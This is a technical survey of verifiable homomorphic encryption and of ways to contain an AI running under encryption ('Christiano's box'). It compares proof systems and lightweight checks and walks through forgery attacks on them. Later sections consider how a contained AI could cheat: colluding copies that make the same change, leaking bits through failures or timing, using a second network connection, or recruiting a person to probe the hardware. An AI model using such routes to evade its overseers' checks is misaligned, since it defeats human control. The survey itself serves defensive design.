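The client has to compare the record exactly, including the order of the inputs. Walter describes a scheme that, when a proof fails, checks it again with the two inputs swapped. Suppose f returns its second input. The attacker applies f to an encrypted 0 followed by a secret bit, but claims to have used the opposite order, for which the answer would always be 0. A strict check would reject this claim, but the scheme accepts the proof after swapping the inputs and reveals the secret bit.

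IND-SA is stronger than funcCPA, which sanitization achieves, because sanitization doesn't check the computation. IND-SA neither implies IND-CCA1 nor follows from it. Walter defines IND-SA only for schemes in which the client encrypts all the data with a secret key. This fits a hospital that encrypts its own records, but not a service that accepts encrypted data from strangers.

Chaturvedi et al. also require a valid proof before decryption. They check the proof and decrypt inside a garbled circuit, which executes a program without exposing its intermediate values. The server can't observe or influence the check, but it can still learn from what the client does afterwards.

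These results assume that honest computations practically never decrypt incorrectly. CKKS doesn't meet that assumption, because even honest results reveal some noise. A proof of exact evaluation rules out malformed ciphertexts but doesn't prevent this leak. Brzuska and colleagues show that, for approximate schemes, vCCA doesn't imply the IND-CPA-D security described earlier, contrary to an informal claim by Manulis and Nguyen. They define a stronger notion that covers both. They also find that the version with double encryption, which anyone can check, doesn't work if decryption can fail, and they propose a replacement.

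The remaining theoretical work is mostly about weaker assumptions. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Chosen-Ciphertext Security from LWE* (Yang, Yu and Susilo, 2026) keeps the double encryption but replaces the general succinct proof with one designed for this purpose. The scheme's security is stronger than IND-CCA1 and needs only LWE and circular security, which FHE requires anyway. It allows only one round of evaluation, so a second evaluator can't continue from the first one's output. *Achieving vCCA security from the linear-only homomorphism assumption* (Checri, Clet and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext except by adding and scaling the ones they were given.

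## How much do these proofs cost, and for which computations?

Proving one TFHE refresh takes about 7 seconds with the best all-round system, roughly 100 times as long as the refresh itself. In 2024 the proof took about 20 minutes. Proofs about the encrypted messages add less work, about 10 to 33 times that of the computation alone, but they leave the evaluator free to choose the ciphertext. For at least one narrow task, multiplying an encrypted list of numbers by a public matrix, a proof of exact evaluation can already save the client time.

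### The 2024 baseline

Later papers usually compare their results with the proof of a TFHE refresh described in the previous section. Zama needed about 20 minutes to produce that proof on a typical rented Amazon server, while the refresh itself takes a fraction of a second.

Zama also tried two zero-knowledge virtual machines, Risc0 and SP1, which can prove that almost any program ran correctly. Both were at least 100 times slower, so one refresh would have taken more than a day. Zama still concluded that verifiable FHE was "on the verge of practicality", because it had handled the hardest operation on reasonable hardware.

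Much of the 20 minutes went into converting polynomials between two forms. The fast transform that FHE software uses for multiplication replaces a polynomial's N coefficients with its values at N special points. But splitting numbers into digits and checking that they are small requires the coefficients, so the proof must include both forms and show that they describe the same polynomial. Zama's system did this by proving every step of the conversion.

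### From minutes to seconds

*Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026) replaces those steps with a comparison at one random point. A toy example uses the polynomial 3 + 2X, with arithmetic modulo 17 and X² = −1. The special points are 4 and 13, because both square to −1 modulo 17, and the polynomial's values there are 11 and 12.

1. The evaluator commits to the coefficients (3, 2) and the values (11, 12).
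2. The verifier picks a random point, say 5. The coefficients give 3 + 2 × 5 = 13.
3. The values give a straight line through (4, 11) and (13, 12). Its slope is 1/9, which is 2 modulo 17, so at 5 the line has height 11 + 2 = 13. The two forms agree.

If the evaluator had claimed the values (11, 13), the slope would be 4 and the height 15, and the check would fail. With 1,024 coefficients and a much larger set of points, a false claim almost never passes.

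An earlier system, HasteBoots, had already avoided the step-by-step conversion with a related method. It comes in versions that differ in how the evaluator commits to its record of the computation. Yeoh and colleagues compare two of them with Northstar and Zama's system on the same task, one TFHE refresh:

| System | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | Proving time / refresh time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
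| Zama | 25 min | 4 ms | 0.2 MB | about 21,000 |
| HasteBoots with Brakedown | 3.25 s | 227 ms | 162.5 MB | about 46 |
| HasteBoots with BaseFold | 106 s | 4.6 ms | 4.9 MB | about 1,500 |
| Northstar | 7.31 s | 32 ms | 0.84 MB | about 103 |

The ratios in the last column use the 71 milliseconds that Yeoh and colleagues report for one encrypted NAND gate, an operation on two bits that includes a refresh. They reran the Brakedown version on a MacBook Pro with an M5 chip. The Zama and BaseFold figures come from the HasteBoots paper, so their ratios are rough.

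Northstar isn't the best in any column, but none of its figures is very bad. The Brakedown version proves a refresh in less than half Northstar's time, but its proof is almost 200 times as large. Northstar also relies on hash functions rather than on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. It needs a suitable prime modulus, so, like Zama's proof, it covers a variant of TFHE rather than the version with a power-of-two modulus.

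A proof is useful to a gatekeeper only if checking it takes less time than repeating the work. Anyone with the public evaluation key could repeat this refresh in about 71 milliseconds. Checking Northstar's proof takes a little under half that time, while checking the Brakedown version takes three times as long as the refresh itself. Proving a single refresh is therefore mainly useful as a step toward proving longer computations, where one short proof could replace much more work.

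Zama had also asked whether folding would work better than checking the previous proof at every step. Folding merges the claim about the current step with the claim about all the earlier ones, so only one claim remains to be proved at the end. *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (Deo and Tremblay Thibault, 2026) tried this with a method whose security relies on lattice problems. The proofs were smaller than the state of the art, but proving and checking took much longer. Deo and Tremblay Thibault suggest that hash functions designed for polynomial arithmetic could help, since each folding step has to prove some hashing.

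### A million refreshes

Northstar's benchmark covers one refresh. Multiplying its figures by a million gives a rough idea of the cost of a longer program. These are calculations, not measurements:

| | One refresh | A million refreshes |
|---|---|---|
| Running it without a proof | 71 ms | 20 hours |
| Proving it | 7.31 s | 85 days |
| Checking the proofs | 32 ms | 8.8 hours |
| Total proof size | 0.84 MB | 840 GB |

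At 20 minutes per refresh, Zama's 2024 prover would have needed 38 years.

A million refreshes is only enough for a short program. If every NAND gate needs one refresh, multiplying two 32-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes roughly 11,000 refreshes, so a million is enough for about 90 multiplications. TFHE can handle several bits in one refresh, which reduces the count, but a useful program may need billions of multiplications. In Christiano's box, the interpreter would have to run an entire AI this way.

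The evaluator could divide the work among many computers, because each proof covers one refresh and the evaluator already knows that refresh's input and output. With 1,000 computers like the one in the benchmark, proving would take about two hours. The total work would stay the same, and the verifier would still have a million proofs to check. The evaluator could reduce the verifier's work by proving that it had checked them all itself, much as Zama did for the rotations inside one refresh, but this would add proving time.

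### Multiplication in CKKS

Many CKKS programs perform a limited number of multiplications and never refresh their ciphertexts. A proof that such a program ran correctly must still cover the relinearization and the change of modulus after each multiplication, which involve digit decomposition and rounding.

In *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (CRYPTO 2025), Cascudo, Costache and colleagues first changed CKKS to make its computations easier to prove. They chose the modulus so that the proof system could use the same polynomials as the encryption and still draw its random challenges from a large enough set. This slowed the encrypted computation slightly. With polynomials of 16,384 coefficients and a modulus of six primes, one multiplication took 8.5 milliseconds, compared with 7.2 for a fast implementation of ordinary CKKS.

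Even with 48 processor threads, proving one multiplication followed by noise flooding would take an estimated 25 seconds. This is about 3,000 times as long as the multiplication itself, if the parameters were similar to those in the speed test.

Showing that coefficients were small was a major part of the prover's work. The 2025 method copied every coefficient into a separate entry, and each entry took up as much space as a whole polynomial. For 1,024 polynomials with 8,192 coefficients each, the prover had to commit to at least four lists of 8.4 million entries.

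In *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) avoid the copying with a packing method that keeps the polynomials in compact form and uses them to answer the verifier's questions about the spread-out version. For their largest test, they estimate that the old size checks would have taken 1 hour and 20 minutes on 48 threads. The new ones take less than 6 minutes on a single thread, so total processor time falls by a factor of more than 600.

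They also shorten the commitments. A single polynomial in a ciphertext can take up 100 to 600 kilobytes, and the 2025 proofs were many times that size. Compared with an existing method, a new batching technique makes the commitment proofs 9.5 times smaller and produces them 2.8 times faster.

With these changes, Cascudo and colleagues can prove the evaluation of small neural networks in minutes on one thread. The networks use between 48 and 192 ciphertext multiplications, with at most two in sequence, which is a large advance on a single multiplication. Part of the total time is an estimate, because they measured the size checks and the main commitments but not the part of the proof that describes how the network's operations connect.

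The test networks are shallow enough to run without bootstrapping. In their slides for the 2025 work, Cascudo and colleagues put a question mark under efficient bootstrapping for their system. CKKS bootstrapping consists largely of multiplications and modulus changes, so their method could probably cover it in principle, but bootstrapping would need many more operations than the test networks do.

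### Matrix products

Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang (2026) considered existing general-purpose approaches largely impractical, so *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* covers a narrower task. The client encrypts a list of numbers and the server multiplies it by a public matrix, a common operation in machine learning. For example, a hospital could encrypt a patient's measurements and have a server compute several risk scores, each a weighted sum of the measurements.

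Because the weights are public, the server only multiplies ciphertexts by small known numbers and adds the results. It never multiplies two ciphertexts together, so the proof doesn't have to cover relinearization or a refresh.

Tremblay Thibault and colleagues report proving times from 0.57 to 101.55 seconds and proofs of 183 to 250 kilobytes across the matrix sizes they tested. The proof grows only with the logarithm of the matrix size, so the ciphertexts soon make up most of the communication as matrices get larger. The encrypted input ranges from 16 kilobytes to 8 megabytes, and the encrypted output from 32 kilobytes to 4 megabytes.

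They judge the scheme by whether it saves the client time. Encrypting the input, checking the proof and decrypting the output should together take less time than the client would need to multiply the unencrypted list by the matrix itself. Their system meets this standard once the matrix is large enough, and near the crossover point the server produces the proof in seconds.

This probably makes it the most practical of the systems that prove exact evaluation, but a neural network also needs nonlinear steps between its matrix products. The client could decrypt each intermediate result, perform the nonlinear step and encrypt again, but would then have to take part in every layer. The parameters also give about 100 bits of security, while Zama aimed for 128.

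Multiplying two large matrices takes much more work. *Dinocchio* (Sotiraki, Wang and Zhang, 2026) divides the proving among many computers. It estimates from small benchmarks that 128 provers would take 9.23 hours for two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, more than 108 times faster than earlier work. The verifier would need less than 16 seconds. The provers' combined time would be about 1,180 hours, so the speedup comes from using more hardware.

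### Proofs about the messages

*Laminate*, introduced in the previous section, proves under encryption that the evaluator computed correctly on the messages. In October 2026, Peshawaria and colleagues replaced their earlier estimates of its performance with measurements from a working implementation.

*Laminate* tests programs with 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, additions and multiplications. One variant takes 21 to 33 times as much work as the FHE computation without a proof, and its proofs are 52 to 54 megabytes long. Another takes 10 to 14 times as much work, but its proofs are larger. If the computation without a proof takes an hour, the server needs very roughly a day with the first variant or half a day with the second. With either variant, the client's work for each request takes much less time than running the program itself.

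Each ciphertext can hold many numbers, so the server needs far fewer ciphertext operations than operations on individual numbers. For example, with 32,768 numbers per ciphertext, it can do 17 billion additions and multiplications with about 524,000 ciphertext operations. The proof adds only a fixed number of multiplications in sequence, however long the program is, which limits the extra noise.

The May 2026 repair to *Laminate*'s packing step added one ciphertext to the proof for each bit of security, so proof sizes reported before then are too small.

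*Lasagne* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also works with BGV and BFV. For a program with 2²⁰ (about a million) operations arranged in 16 layers, the system produces a 30-megabyte proof in 6 to 12 minutes on one processor core. For a program of this size, the paper reports proving times of 2.27 hours for Phalanx and 9.26 hours for Blind Fractal, two earlier systems. The Phalanx proof is 61.4 megabytes.

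If the program can perform the same steps on 16 numbers at once, the proving time falls to 4 or 5 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also applied *Lasagne* to a face recognition program, and the results agreed with their time estimates.

*Lasagne* takes 6 to 12 minutes for a million operations, or less than a millisecond each, whereas Northstar takes 7.31 seconds for one NAND gate. A NAND gate works only on single bits, so the real difference is even larger. But *Lasagne* doesn't have to prove anything about noise, digits or rounding, and unlike Northstar, it doesn't fix the output ciphertext.

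### What each system covers

| System | Refresh | Key switching | Depth | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zama and Northstar | proved | proved | one refresh | anyone |
| Cascudo and colleagues | not demonstrated | proved | two multiplications in sequence in the tests | anyone |
| Tremblay Thibault and colleagues | not needed | not needed | one matrix product | anyone |
| *Laminate* and *Lasagne* | outside the proof | outside the proof | limited, with layers fixed in advance | the key holder |

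Key switching here includes relinearization, a special case of it. The proof in the last row doesn't cover refresh or key switching because they don't change the messages, so an evaluator could use both without complicating the statement it has to prove. No published benchmark here covers a program of arbitrary depth, although TFHE's refresh allows such programs in principle.

The systems also differ in what happens when the evaluator learns how the key holder reacts. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues classify proofs about ciphertexts as actively secure, meaning that security holds even if the evaluator deviates from the protocol, and proofs computed under encryption as passively secure, meaning that security assumes the evaluator follows it. Active security still requires the client to check the inputs and the function as well as the proof, as explained in the previous section.

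Yeoh and colleagues say that proofs computed under encryption leak at least one bit of information about the plaintext. Cascudo and colleagues also warn that an attacker can exploit the verification result. A client that uses *Laminate* or *Lasagne* should therefore hide from the server whether each proof passed.

Neither kind of proof stops the leak from honest CKKS results, which is a reason to use noise flooding, as in the 25-second example. The key holder can add this noise after decryption, before sharing the result, so that the evaluator can't choose it.

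Beyond the refresh benchmark, the published times can't be used to rank the systems. Zhang and colleagues used one core, Cascudo and colleagues estimated their earlier system's time with 48 threads, and Sotiraki and colleagues counted 128 separate provers. The operations also differ, since a NAND gate, a multiplication of two numbers and a CKKS multiplication of two long lists require very different amounts of work. *Laminate*'s overhead is easier to interpret because it compares proved and unproved versions of the same program, but it applies to large, regular computations that suit BGV and BFV well. A program with many branches or comparisons could have a much higher overhead.

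The *Systematic Review on Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, April 2026) found significant gaps in the theory and practical deployment of verifiable FHE. Measured results for Northstar and *Laminate* came out later that year and narrow the practical gap, but Northstar proves only one refresh and *Laminate* doesn't control the output ciphertext. Zama asked in 2024 how to extend the proof from one refresh to a whole program. That question still matters most for a box, where the gatekeeper needs proof that a very long computation was evaluated exactly.

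## Can cheaper checks, re-execution or trusted hardware replace a proof?

Re-execution and trusted hardware can replace a proof, but each needs an extra assumption. Re-execution assumes that two machines won't return the same wrong result, and trusted hardware assumes that nobody has broken it. Under these assumptions, both can guarantee exact evaluation with far less overhead than a succinct proof. The other lightweight checks attach tags to the data or hide test values in it. Those that work with modern FHE schemes guarantee at most plaintext correctness, and an attack published in 2025 defeats the most capable of them.

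### Tags that survive computation

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only someone with a secret key can produce. An ordinary tag stops matching if the data changes. A homomorphic MAC lets the evaluator combine the input tags into a valid tag for the result, but only if the evaluator computes the agreed function.

For example, suppose we work modulo 17 and the client's secret point is Y = 5. To tag the number 3, the client picks a secret random number, say 13, and finds the line that equals 3 at Y = 0 and 13 at Y = 5. That line is 3 + 2Y, and the tag is its slope, 2. To tag the number 4, the client picks the secret number 9, which gives the line 4 + Y and the tag 1.

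1. The evaluator multiplies the two lines and gets 12 + 11Y + 2Y². The constant term, 12, is the answer to 3 × 4.
2. The client puts Y = 5 into the result and gets 12 + 55 + 50 = 117, or 15 modulo 17.
3. The client multiplies its own secret numbers, 13 × 9 = 117, which is also 15. It accepts the answer.

An evaluator that changes the 12 to a 13 has to adjust the other coefficients to keep the value at Y = 5 the same, but it doesn't know that the secret point is 5.

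This kind of tag grows with each successive multiplication. The product of two lines needs three coefficients, and the number roughly doubles with every further level, so ten levels can need 1,025. The client also has to run the whole computation on its secret numbers to know what result to expect.

There are three ways to combine a MAC with FHE, and Viand and colleagues find a serious limit in each:

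- The client can tag the ciphertext. This fixes the output ciphertext, so it gives exact evaluation. But the tags must then survive every operation on ciphertexts, including relinearization. The scheme of this kind that Fiore and colleagues built allows at most one multiplication in sequence.
- The client can tag the message and send the tag alongside the ciphertext. The tag must then hide the message by itself. The known construction relies on multilinear maps, an advanced tool, and it is unclear how to extend it to the maintenance operations of modern schemes.
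- The client can tag the message and encrypt the tag along with it. Relinearization and refresh don't change what a ciphertext encrypts, so they don't disturb the tag. This is the most flexible approach, but it gives only plaintext correctness.

In an early construction of the third kind, by Rosario Gennaro and Daniel Wichs, checking the result takes as much work as the computation itself. Dario Catalano and Dario Fiore made checking faster with polynomial tags like the ones above, but only for computations of limited depth.

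MACs also don't work if the server contributes data of its own, even public data, because only the client can make tags for new inputs. This isn't a problem for Christiano's box, where the experimenter encrypts everything.

### Hiding test values among the data

Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics*, developed the third approach into a software library called VERITAS. It supports every operation of BFV and BGV, including rotation and bootstrapping. The client encodes its data in one of two ways and encrypts it, and the server then computes on the ciphertexts as usual.

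The first encoding mixes copies of the message with test values. A BFV ciphertext can hold a list of numbers, each in its own slot, and the server applies the same function to every slot. With four slots, the client might encrypt

(v₁, m, m, v₂),

where m is the message and v₁ and v₂ are random test values. The client knows f(v₁) and f(v₂) from an earlier calculation. After decrypting the result, it checks that the two test slots are correct and that the other two agree.

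To avoid detection, a cheating server has to change both copies of f(m) in the same way and leave the two tests unchanged. There are six ways to place two tests in four slots, so a blind guess succeeds one time in six. With 64 slots, half of them tests, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

The second encoding is an encrypted version of the polynomial tags. The client encrypts the coefficients of a polynomial instead of filling many slots with copies, and later checks the result at its secret point.

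The test values don't depend on the data, so the client can calculate the expected results in advance or leave this to anyone who doesn't cooperate with the server. Chatel and colleagues report that the checks add less than three times the original computation for predicting disease from genetic data, and less than the original amount for a two-layer neural network that recognises images. They also report that communication at most triples. These overheads are far below those of proofs computed under encryption.

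In the library's security argument, Chatel and colleagues assume that the server never learns what a ciphertext decrypted to or whether a check passed. To make this realistic, they suggest that the client send a fixed number of requests at regular intervals, including dummy ones, and then reset the system. Christiano's experimenter decrypts one verdict and sends nothing back, which easily satisfies the assumption.

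### Finding the tests without reading them

Cheon and Jang (2025) show in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* that the server can compute the tests' positions under encryption instead of guessing them, then use the encrypted result to change only the other slots.

Suppose the client works modulo 17 and encrypts (5, 3, 3, 11), where 3 is the message and 5 and 11 are the tests. If the agreed function is squaring, the correct output is (8, 9, 9, 2), because 25 reduces to 8 and 121 reduces to 2 modulo 17.

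The server needs to test whether two encrypted numbers, x and y, are equal. Modulo 17, any nonzero number to the power 16 is 1, while 0 to the power 16 is 0. So 1 − (x − y)¹⁶ is 1 if x and y are equal and 0 if they differ. The server can compute this with four squarings and two subtractions, without seeing x, y or the answer.

1. It rotates the encrypted list one place to the left, which gives (3, 3, 11, 5), and compares this with the original slot by slot. Only the second slot matches, so the result is an encryption of (0, 1, 0, 0).
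2. It rotates the list one place to the right and compares again. This gives (0, 0, 1, 0). Rotating by two places gives no matches.
3. It adds these results together and gets an encryption of (0, 1, 1, 0), which marks the two copies of the message.
4. It adds this list to the honest output, which becomes (8, 10, 10, 2).

Both tests are correct and both copies agree, so the client accepts 10 as the square of 3. The server still doesn't know which slots were tests.

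The attack always works if the scheme is fully homomorphic, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. If the scheme allows only short computations, it may not be able to run the comparison the attack needs. BFV users often work modulo 65,537, where comparing two numbers takes 16 squarings in sequence. A client that allows only three multiplications in sequence and withholds the keys needed to refresh ciphertexts would stop this version of the attack.

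Cheon and Jang also defeat the polynomial encoding with certainty when the scheme is fully homomorphic. Their forged output gives the expected value in the client's check but contains the wrong answer. The toy tags show how this can be possible without knowing the secret point. The polynomial 1 − Y¹⁶ is 1 at Y = 0, and it is 0 at every other point modulo 17. Adding it to 12 + 11Y + 2Y² changes the answer to 13 but leaves the value at Y = 5 unchanged. (A client that expects three coefficients would notice a sixteenth power, so this particular trick needs a computation long enough to produce one.)

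### The same weakness in a repeated-query check

The other target was a scheme that Martin Albrecht and colleagues presented at the EUROCRYPT conference in 2024. It computes a pseudorandom function, which turns an input and a secret key into an output that looks random. The client learns the output for its input but not the server's key, and the server doesn't learn the input.

The client checks the server by repeating its real queries and mixing them with tests. At the suggested parameters, it sends each of its 105 real inputs 11 times, adds 10 test inputs whose outputs it already knows, and shuffles all 1,165 queries. It accepts the results if the test outputs are correct and all copies of each real input give the same output.

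A server that guesses has to pick exactly the 11 copies of one input. It succeeds with probability about 2⁻⁸⁰, which is the security level the parameters were chosen to provide.

But the server can choose a condition that about 1 in 32 inputs satisfy, such as five particular bits all being 1, and change the output only when the condition holds. It adds the five encrypted bits, uses a lookup table to turn a total of 5 into 1 and any other total into 0, and adds the result to the output. Copies of the same input either all satisfy the condition or all fail it, so their outputs still agree.

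The designers had limited what the server could compute by withholding a key-switching key. Bootstrapping a TFHE ciphertext leaves it under a different key, and the server would need the key-switching key to bootstrap it again. The server can therefore perform only one layer of bootstrapping, which is enough for the lookup.

The forgery succeeds if none of the 10 tests satisfies the condition and at least one of the 105 real inputs does:

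(31/32)¹⁰ × (1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁵) = 0.728 × 0.964 = 0.702.

This is the 70.2% success rate in the preprint of *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*. The conference version's abstract more cautiously gives the parameters "at most 10 bits of concrete security". Ten bits would mean roughly one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so the preprint's figure is much worse for the scheme.

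### Can the client hide its tests better?

More tests don't help enough. With 100 test inputs instead of 10, the same condition would still succeed about 4% of the time, and the server could improve its chances by choosing a rarer condition.

Separate keys don't solve the problem either. If the client encrypted each slot of the VERITAS list under a different key, the server could no longer compare slots, but it could still apply a condition that holds for 1 value in 32 to each slot separately. With 32 copies of the message and 32 tests, there is about a 1% chance that the message would satisfy the condition and none of the tests would, compared with one chance in 1.8 × 10¹⁸ for a blind guess.

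The most direct defence is to restrict the evaluator to short computations. The scheme by Albrecht and colleagues already did this, but one layer of computation was still enough for an attack. The client has to show that no useful attack fits within the limit, which is harder than showing that the agreed function fits. This defence also rules out long computations, such as running an AI under encryption.

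*VERITAS* (2024), the published version of the library's paper, appeared before the attack. Its designers don't seem to have published a reply.

FHE lets the server compute on values it can't read, including whether a slot contains a test. These checks wrongly assume that the server can only guess which slots contain tests. A check that relies on hidden data therefore needs a security proof that covers everything the server can compute under encryption.

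### The blind hash

*vFHE*, by Qian Lou and colleagues, requires even less computation but has a simpler flaw. It is unrelated to the proof frameworks of the same name described earlier. The scheme adds an encrypted checksum to a matrix before the server multiplies it by another matrix.

Suppose the client's matrix A has rows (1, 3) and (4, 2), and its secret hash vector is h = (2, 5). The client adds 2 times the first row to 5 times the second to get the checksum row (22, 16), then encrypts all three rows. The server multiplies them by a column B = (1, 2) and returns encryptions of 7, 8 and 54. The client decrypts the results and calculates 2 × 7 + 5 × 8 = 54, which matches the last number, so it accepts (7, 8).

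In the tests, this raised the server's time from 2,078 to 2,124 milliseconds, about 2%, and the client's total time from 57.3 to 58.5 milliseconds. The security argument is informal and depends on the server not knowing h. If the server changed the 7 to an 8 and changed nothing else, the client would calculate 56 instead of 54 and notice the error.

Lou and colleagues note that if A is an invertible square matrix, multiplying the checksum row by the inverse of A reveals h. Encryption stops the server from reading h, but the server could still compute it under encryption and use it to adjust the checksum, as in the attack on VERITAS. To prevent this, they propose making A non-square or adding a secret error to the checksum.

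But the server can forge a result without using h. If it doubles everything, it returns 14, 16 and 108. The client calculates 2 × 14 + 5 × 16 = 108 and accepts. The server can also replace B with any other column, because the client's check doesn't involve B. Three zeros pass as well. Using a non-square matrix doesn't prevent these forgeries.

The check can therefore catch random faults and clumsy tampering, but it doesn't show that the server used the right weights. It also works only for linear steps. If the server squares every entry, the squared checksum generally doesn't match the checksum of the squares. So the basic blind hash doesn't guarantee plaintext correctness against a dishonest server, let alone exact evaluation.

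### Running the computation twice

The key holder can also give the same job to two machines and compare the results. Evaluation in BFV, BGV, TFHE and CKKS is deterministic, so two honest machines that follow the same instructions return bit-for-bit identical ciphertexts. A gatekeeper can compare the ciphertexts, or short hashes of them, without any key.

Running the computation on two machines guarantees exact evaluation if the results match and at least one machine ran it correctly. This takes about twice as much computing as a single run. A million TFHE refreshes would take about 40 machine-hours on the hardware in Northstar's benchmark, compared with 85 days to prove them.

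The second machine can't read the data, because it also receives only ciphertexts and public keys. But it holds another copy of the ciphertexts, which could be decrypted if the secret key leaks later.

As with a proof of exact evaluation, the agreed instructions must fix every detail. Even then, two machines that both follow them can produce different outputs, because fast TFHE software uses floating-point arithmetic and different processors may round the last digit differently. The key holder can avoid false alarms by requiring integer arithmetic, or software that rounds identically on both machines.

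The main assumption behind re-execution is that the two machines don't make the same dishonest change. Separate owners may be enough when the suspects are companies, but not when the suspect is an AI that carries out the evaluation and both machines run copies of it. Each copy could add 32 to b in the final ciphertext, and their results would match even if they never communicated. The second evaluator should therefore be a different program, preferably a much simpler one.

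If the results differ, the gatekeeper knows that something went wrong but not which machine to believe. It could ask a third machine, but there is a cheaper method if both machines record a hash of their memory after every step:

1. The gatekeeper asks for both hashes at the halfway point. If they match, the first difference lies in the second half; if not, it lies in the first half.
2. It repeats this until it finds the first step on which the machines disagree. For a million refreshes, this takes 20 rounds.
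3. It carries out that one refresh itself, which takes about 71 milliseconds, and sees which machine was wrong.

With this method, the gatekeeper accepts the correct result if at least one machine is honest. It still needs the genuine evaluation key and a way to check the disputed step's data against the recorded hashes.

Arbitrum, which processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, settles disputes in a similar way. Fhenix's white paper *FHE-Rollups* describes a partial prototype that combines Arbitrum's Nitro prover with Zama's TFHE-rs library. This suggests that disputes over FHE computations can fit into existing software, although a vendor's partial prototype is weak evidence that the approach works for large programs.

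Repeating only a random sample of the refreshes is much less useful, because one wrong refresh can be enough to flip the arbiter's verdict. If the evaluator altered only one refresh and the gatekeeper repeats 1% of them, the gatekeeper has a 1% chance of catching the change.

### Hardware that vouches for the program

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which program ran. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, explains that the chip limits what a program can do and keeps a record of the software it has run, which the user can then check.

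For FHE, the statement should include hashes of the evaluation program, the input ciphertexts, the evaluation key and the output ciphertext. The gatekeeper checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If the program is deterministic and the hardware works as intended, passing both checks guarantees exact evaluation. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer's public key can check the statement, and checking takes almost no time however long the computation was.

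Viand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a series of attacks had cast doubt on the confidentiality of enclaves, but that their integrity protections had mostly held up in practice. FHE needs only integrity from an enclave, because the data stay encrypted even inside it. Viand and colleagues compared their own proofs with a design of this kind, FHE-in-TEE, which can run modern schemes with little or no change.

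The main practical difficulty is that FHE ciphertexts and evaluation keys are very large, while enclaves usually have less memory and computing power than the rest of the machine. Lou and colleagues cite overheads of 3 to 30 times for running all or part of an FHE computation in a TEE.

Argos, a research prototype, avoids most of this overhead by protecting only the integrity of the program and its data, not their confidentiality. Its only secrets are the ones used for attestation, and it keeps these in a separate chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), where software on the main processor can't reach them. An attacker who spies on the processor's memory or timing therefore finds only ciphertexts and public keys.

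TPMs are slow, so frequent use would delay a computation. Argos adapts the attestation protocol to FHE so that it adds a fixed overhead, however long the computation runs. Reported overheads are 3% to 6% for FHE evaluation and 8% for more complex protocols. Argos works on ordinary processors made since 2008 and needs no special enclave hardware.

### When the hardware's owner is the attacker

Attacks published in late 2025 weaken the case for relying on enclave attestation. In WireTap and TEE.fail, researchers connected a probe to the wires between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recovered keys that Intel enclaves use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can sign a statement that the agreed program produced a particular output, even if that program never ran. Encrypting the data doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can forge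 the attestation without reading the data.

These attacks need physical access to the machine. An outsourcing company has that access, so a hospital that suspects the company shouldn't rely on enclave attestation alone. An AI that has taken over the software on a server can't attach a probe to the circuit board unless it persuades or pays a person to do so. If the experimenter guards the building, attestation protects much better against an AI than against the hardware's owner.

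Argos keeps its attestation keys out of main memory, so a memory probe wouldn't find them. But it is designed to protect those keys from software-based attackers. An owner could instead attack the TPM, or tamper with the signals the main processor sends to it, so that the TPM signs a false record.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Guarantee | Extra cost | What it relies on | Who can check |
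|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC on the ciphertext | exact evaluation | limited to one multiplication in sequence | a secret MAC key | the holder of the MAC key |
| VERITAS | plaintext correctness, but broken for fully homomorphic schemes | under 3 times in the examples above | tests that the evaluator can't find or avoid | the key holder |
| Blind hash | neither, against a dishonest evaluator | about 2% | an evaluator that makes only random errors | the key holder |
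| Re-execution | exact evaluation | about 100% | two machines that don't cheat in the same way | anyone |
| Attestation | exact evaluation | 3–8% with Argos | intact hardware and signing keys | anyone |

A gatekeeper can combine the last two methods by running the computation on two attested machines that are made by different manufacturers and controlled by different parties. To pass off a false result, an attacker would have to break both kinds of hardware and make both machines return the same wrong ciphertext. Running both machines takes a little more than twice the original computation, or about a fiftieth of the computation Northstar needs to prove a TFHE refresh.

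## What can still get out when proofs and sanitization are combined?

Very little gets out if the gatekeeper checks the proof, deletes it, and sanitizes the ciphertext with its own random numbers. If it also releases a ciphertext of the same size at the same time whatever happens, someone watching the connection learns practically nothing. The key holder learns the agreed answer and at most one extra bit per job, which the evaluator can send by failing on purpose. These limits apply only to what passes through the gatekeeper, so an evaluator with a second network connection could send data out that way.

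### The order of the steps

Suppose the evaluator in Christiano's box has run the arbiter. It returns a one-bit verdict as an FHEW ciphertext c, with a succinct proof that c is the exact output of the agreed computation. The gatekeeper then takes four steps:

1. It checks the proof against c, the input ciphertexts, the function and the evaluation key.
2. It deletes the proof.
3. It sanitizes c, which gives a new ciphertext c′.
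4. It sends c′ to the key holder and deletes c.

The check has to come before sanitization because the proof is about the unsanitized ciphertext c. Sanitization changes almost every number in the ciphertext, so the proof would fail for the sanitized ciphertext c′. The evaluator must also have no way to show c or the proof to anyone else.

Here is what the evaluator can choose along the way:

| Channel | Choice without precautions | Precaution | What remains |
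|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | none with exact evaluation, about 4,508 bits with plaintext correctness | sanitize it | practically nothing |
| Proof | at most its length | delete it | nothing |
| Pass or fail | one bit per attempt | allow one attempt and always release a ciphertext | one bit, for the key holder only |
| Time of reply | about 12 bits, if any second within an hour will do | release at a fixed time | nothing |
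| Decrypted message | whatever the function and its inputs allow | agree on a short output | at most the length of the output |

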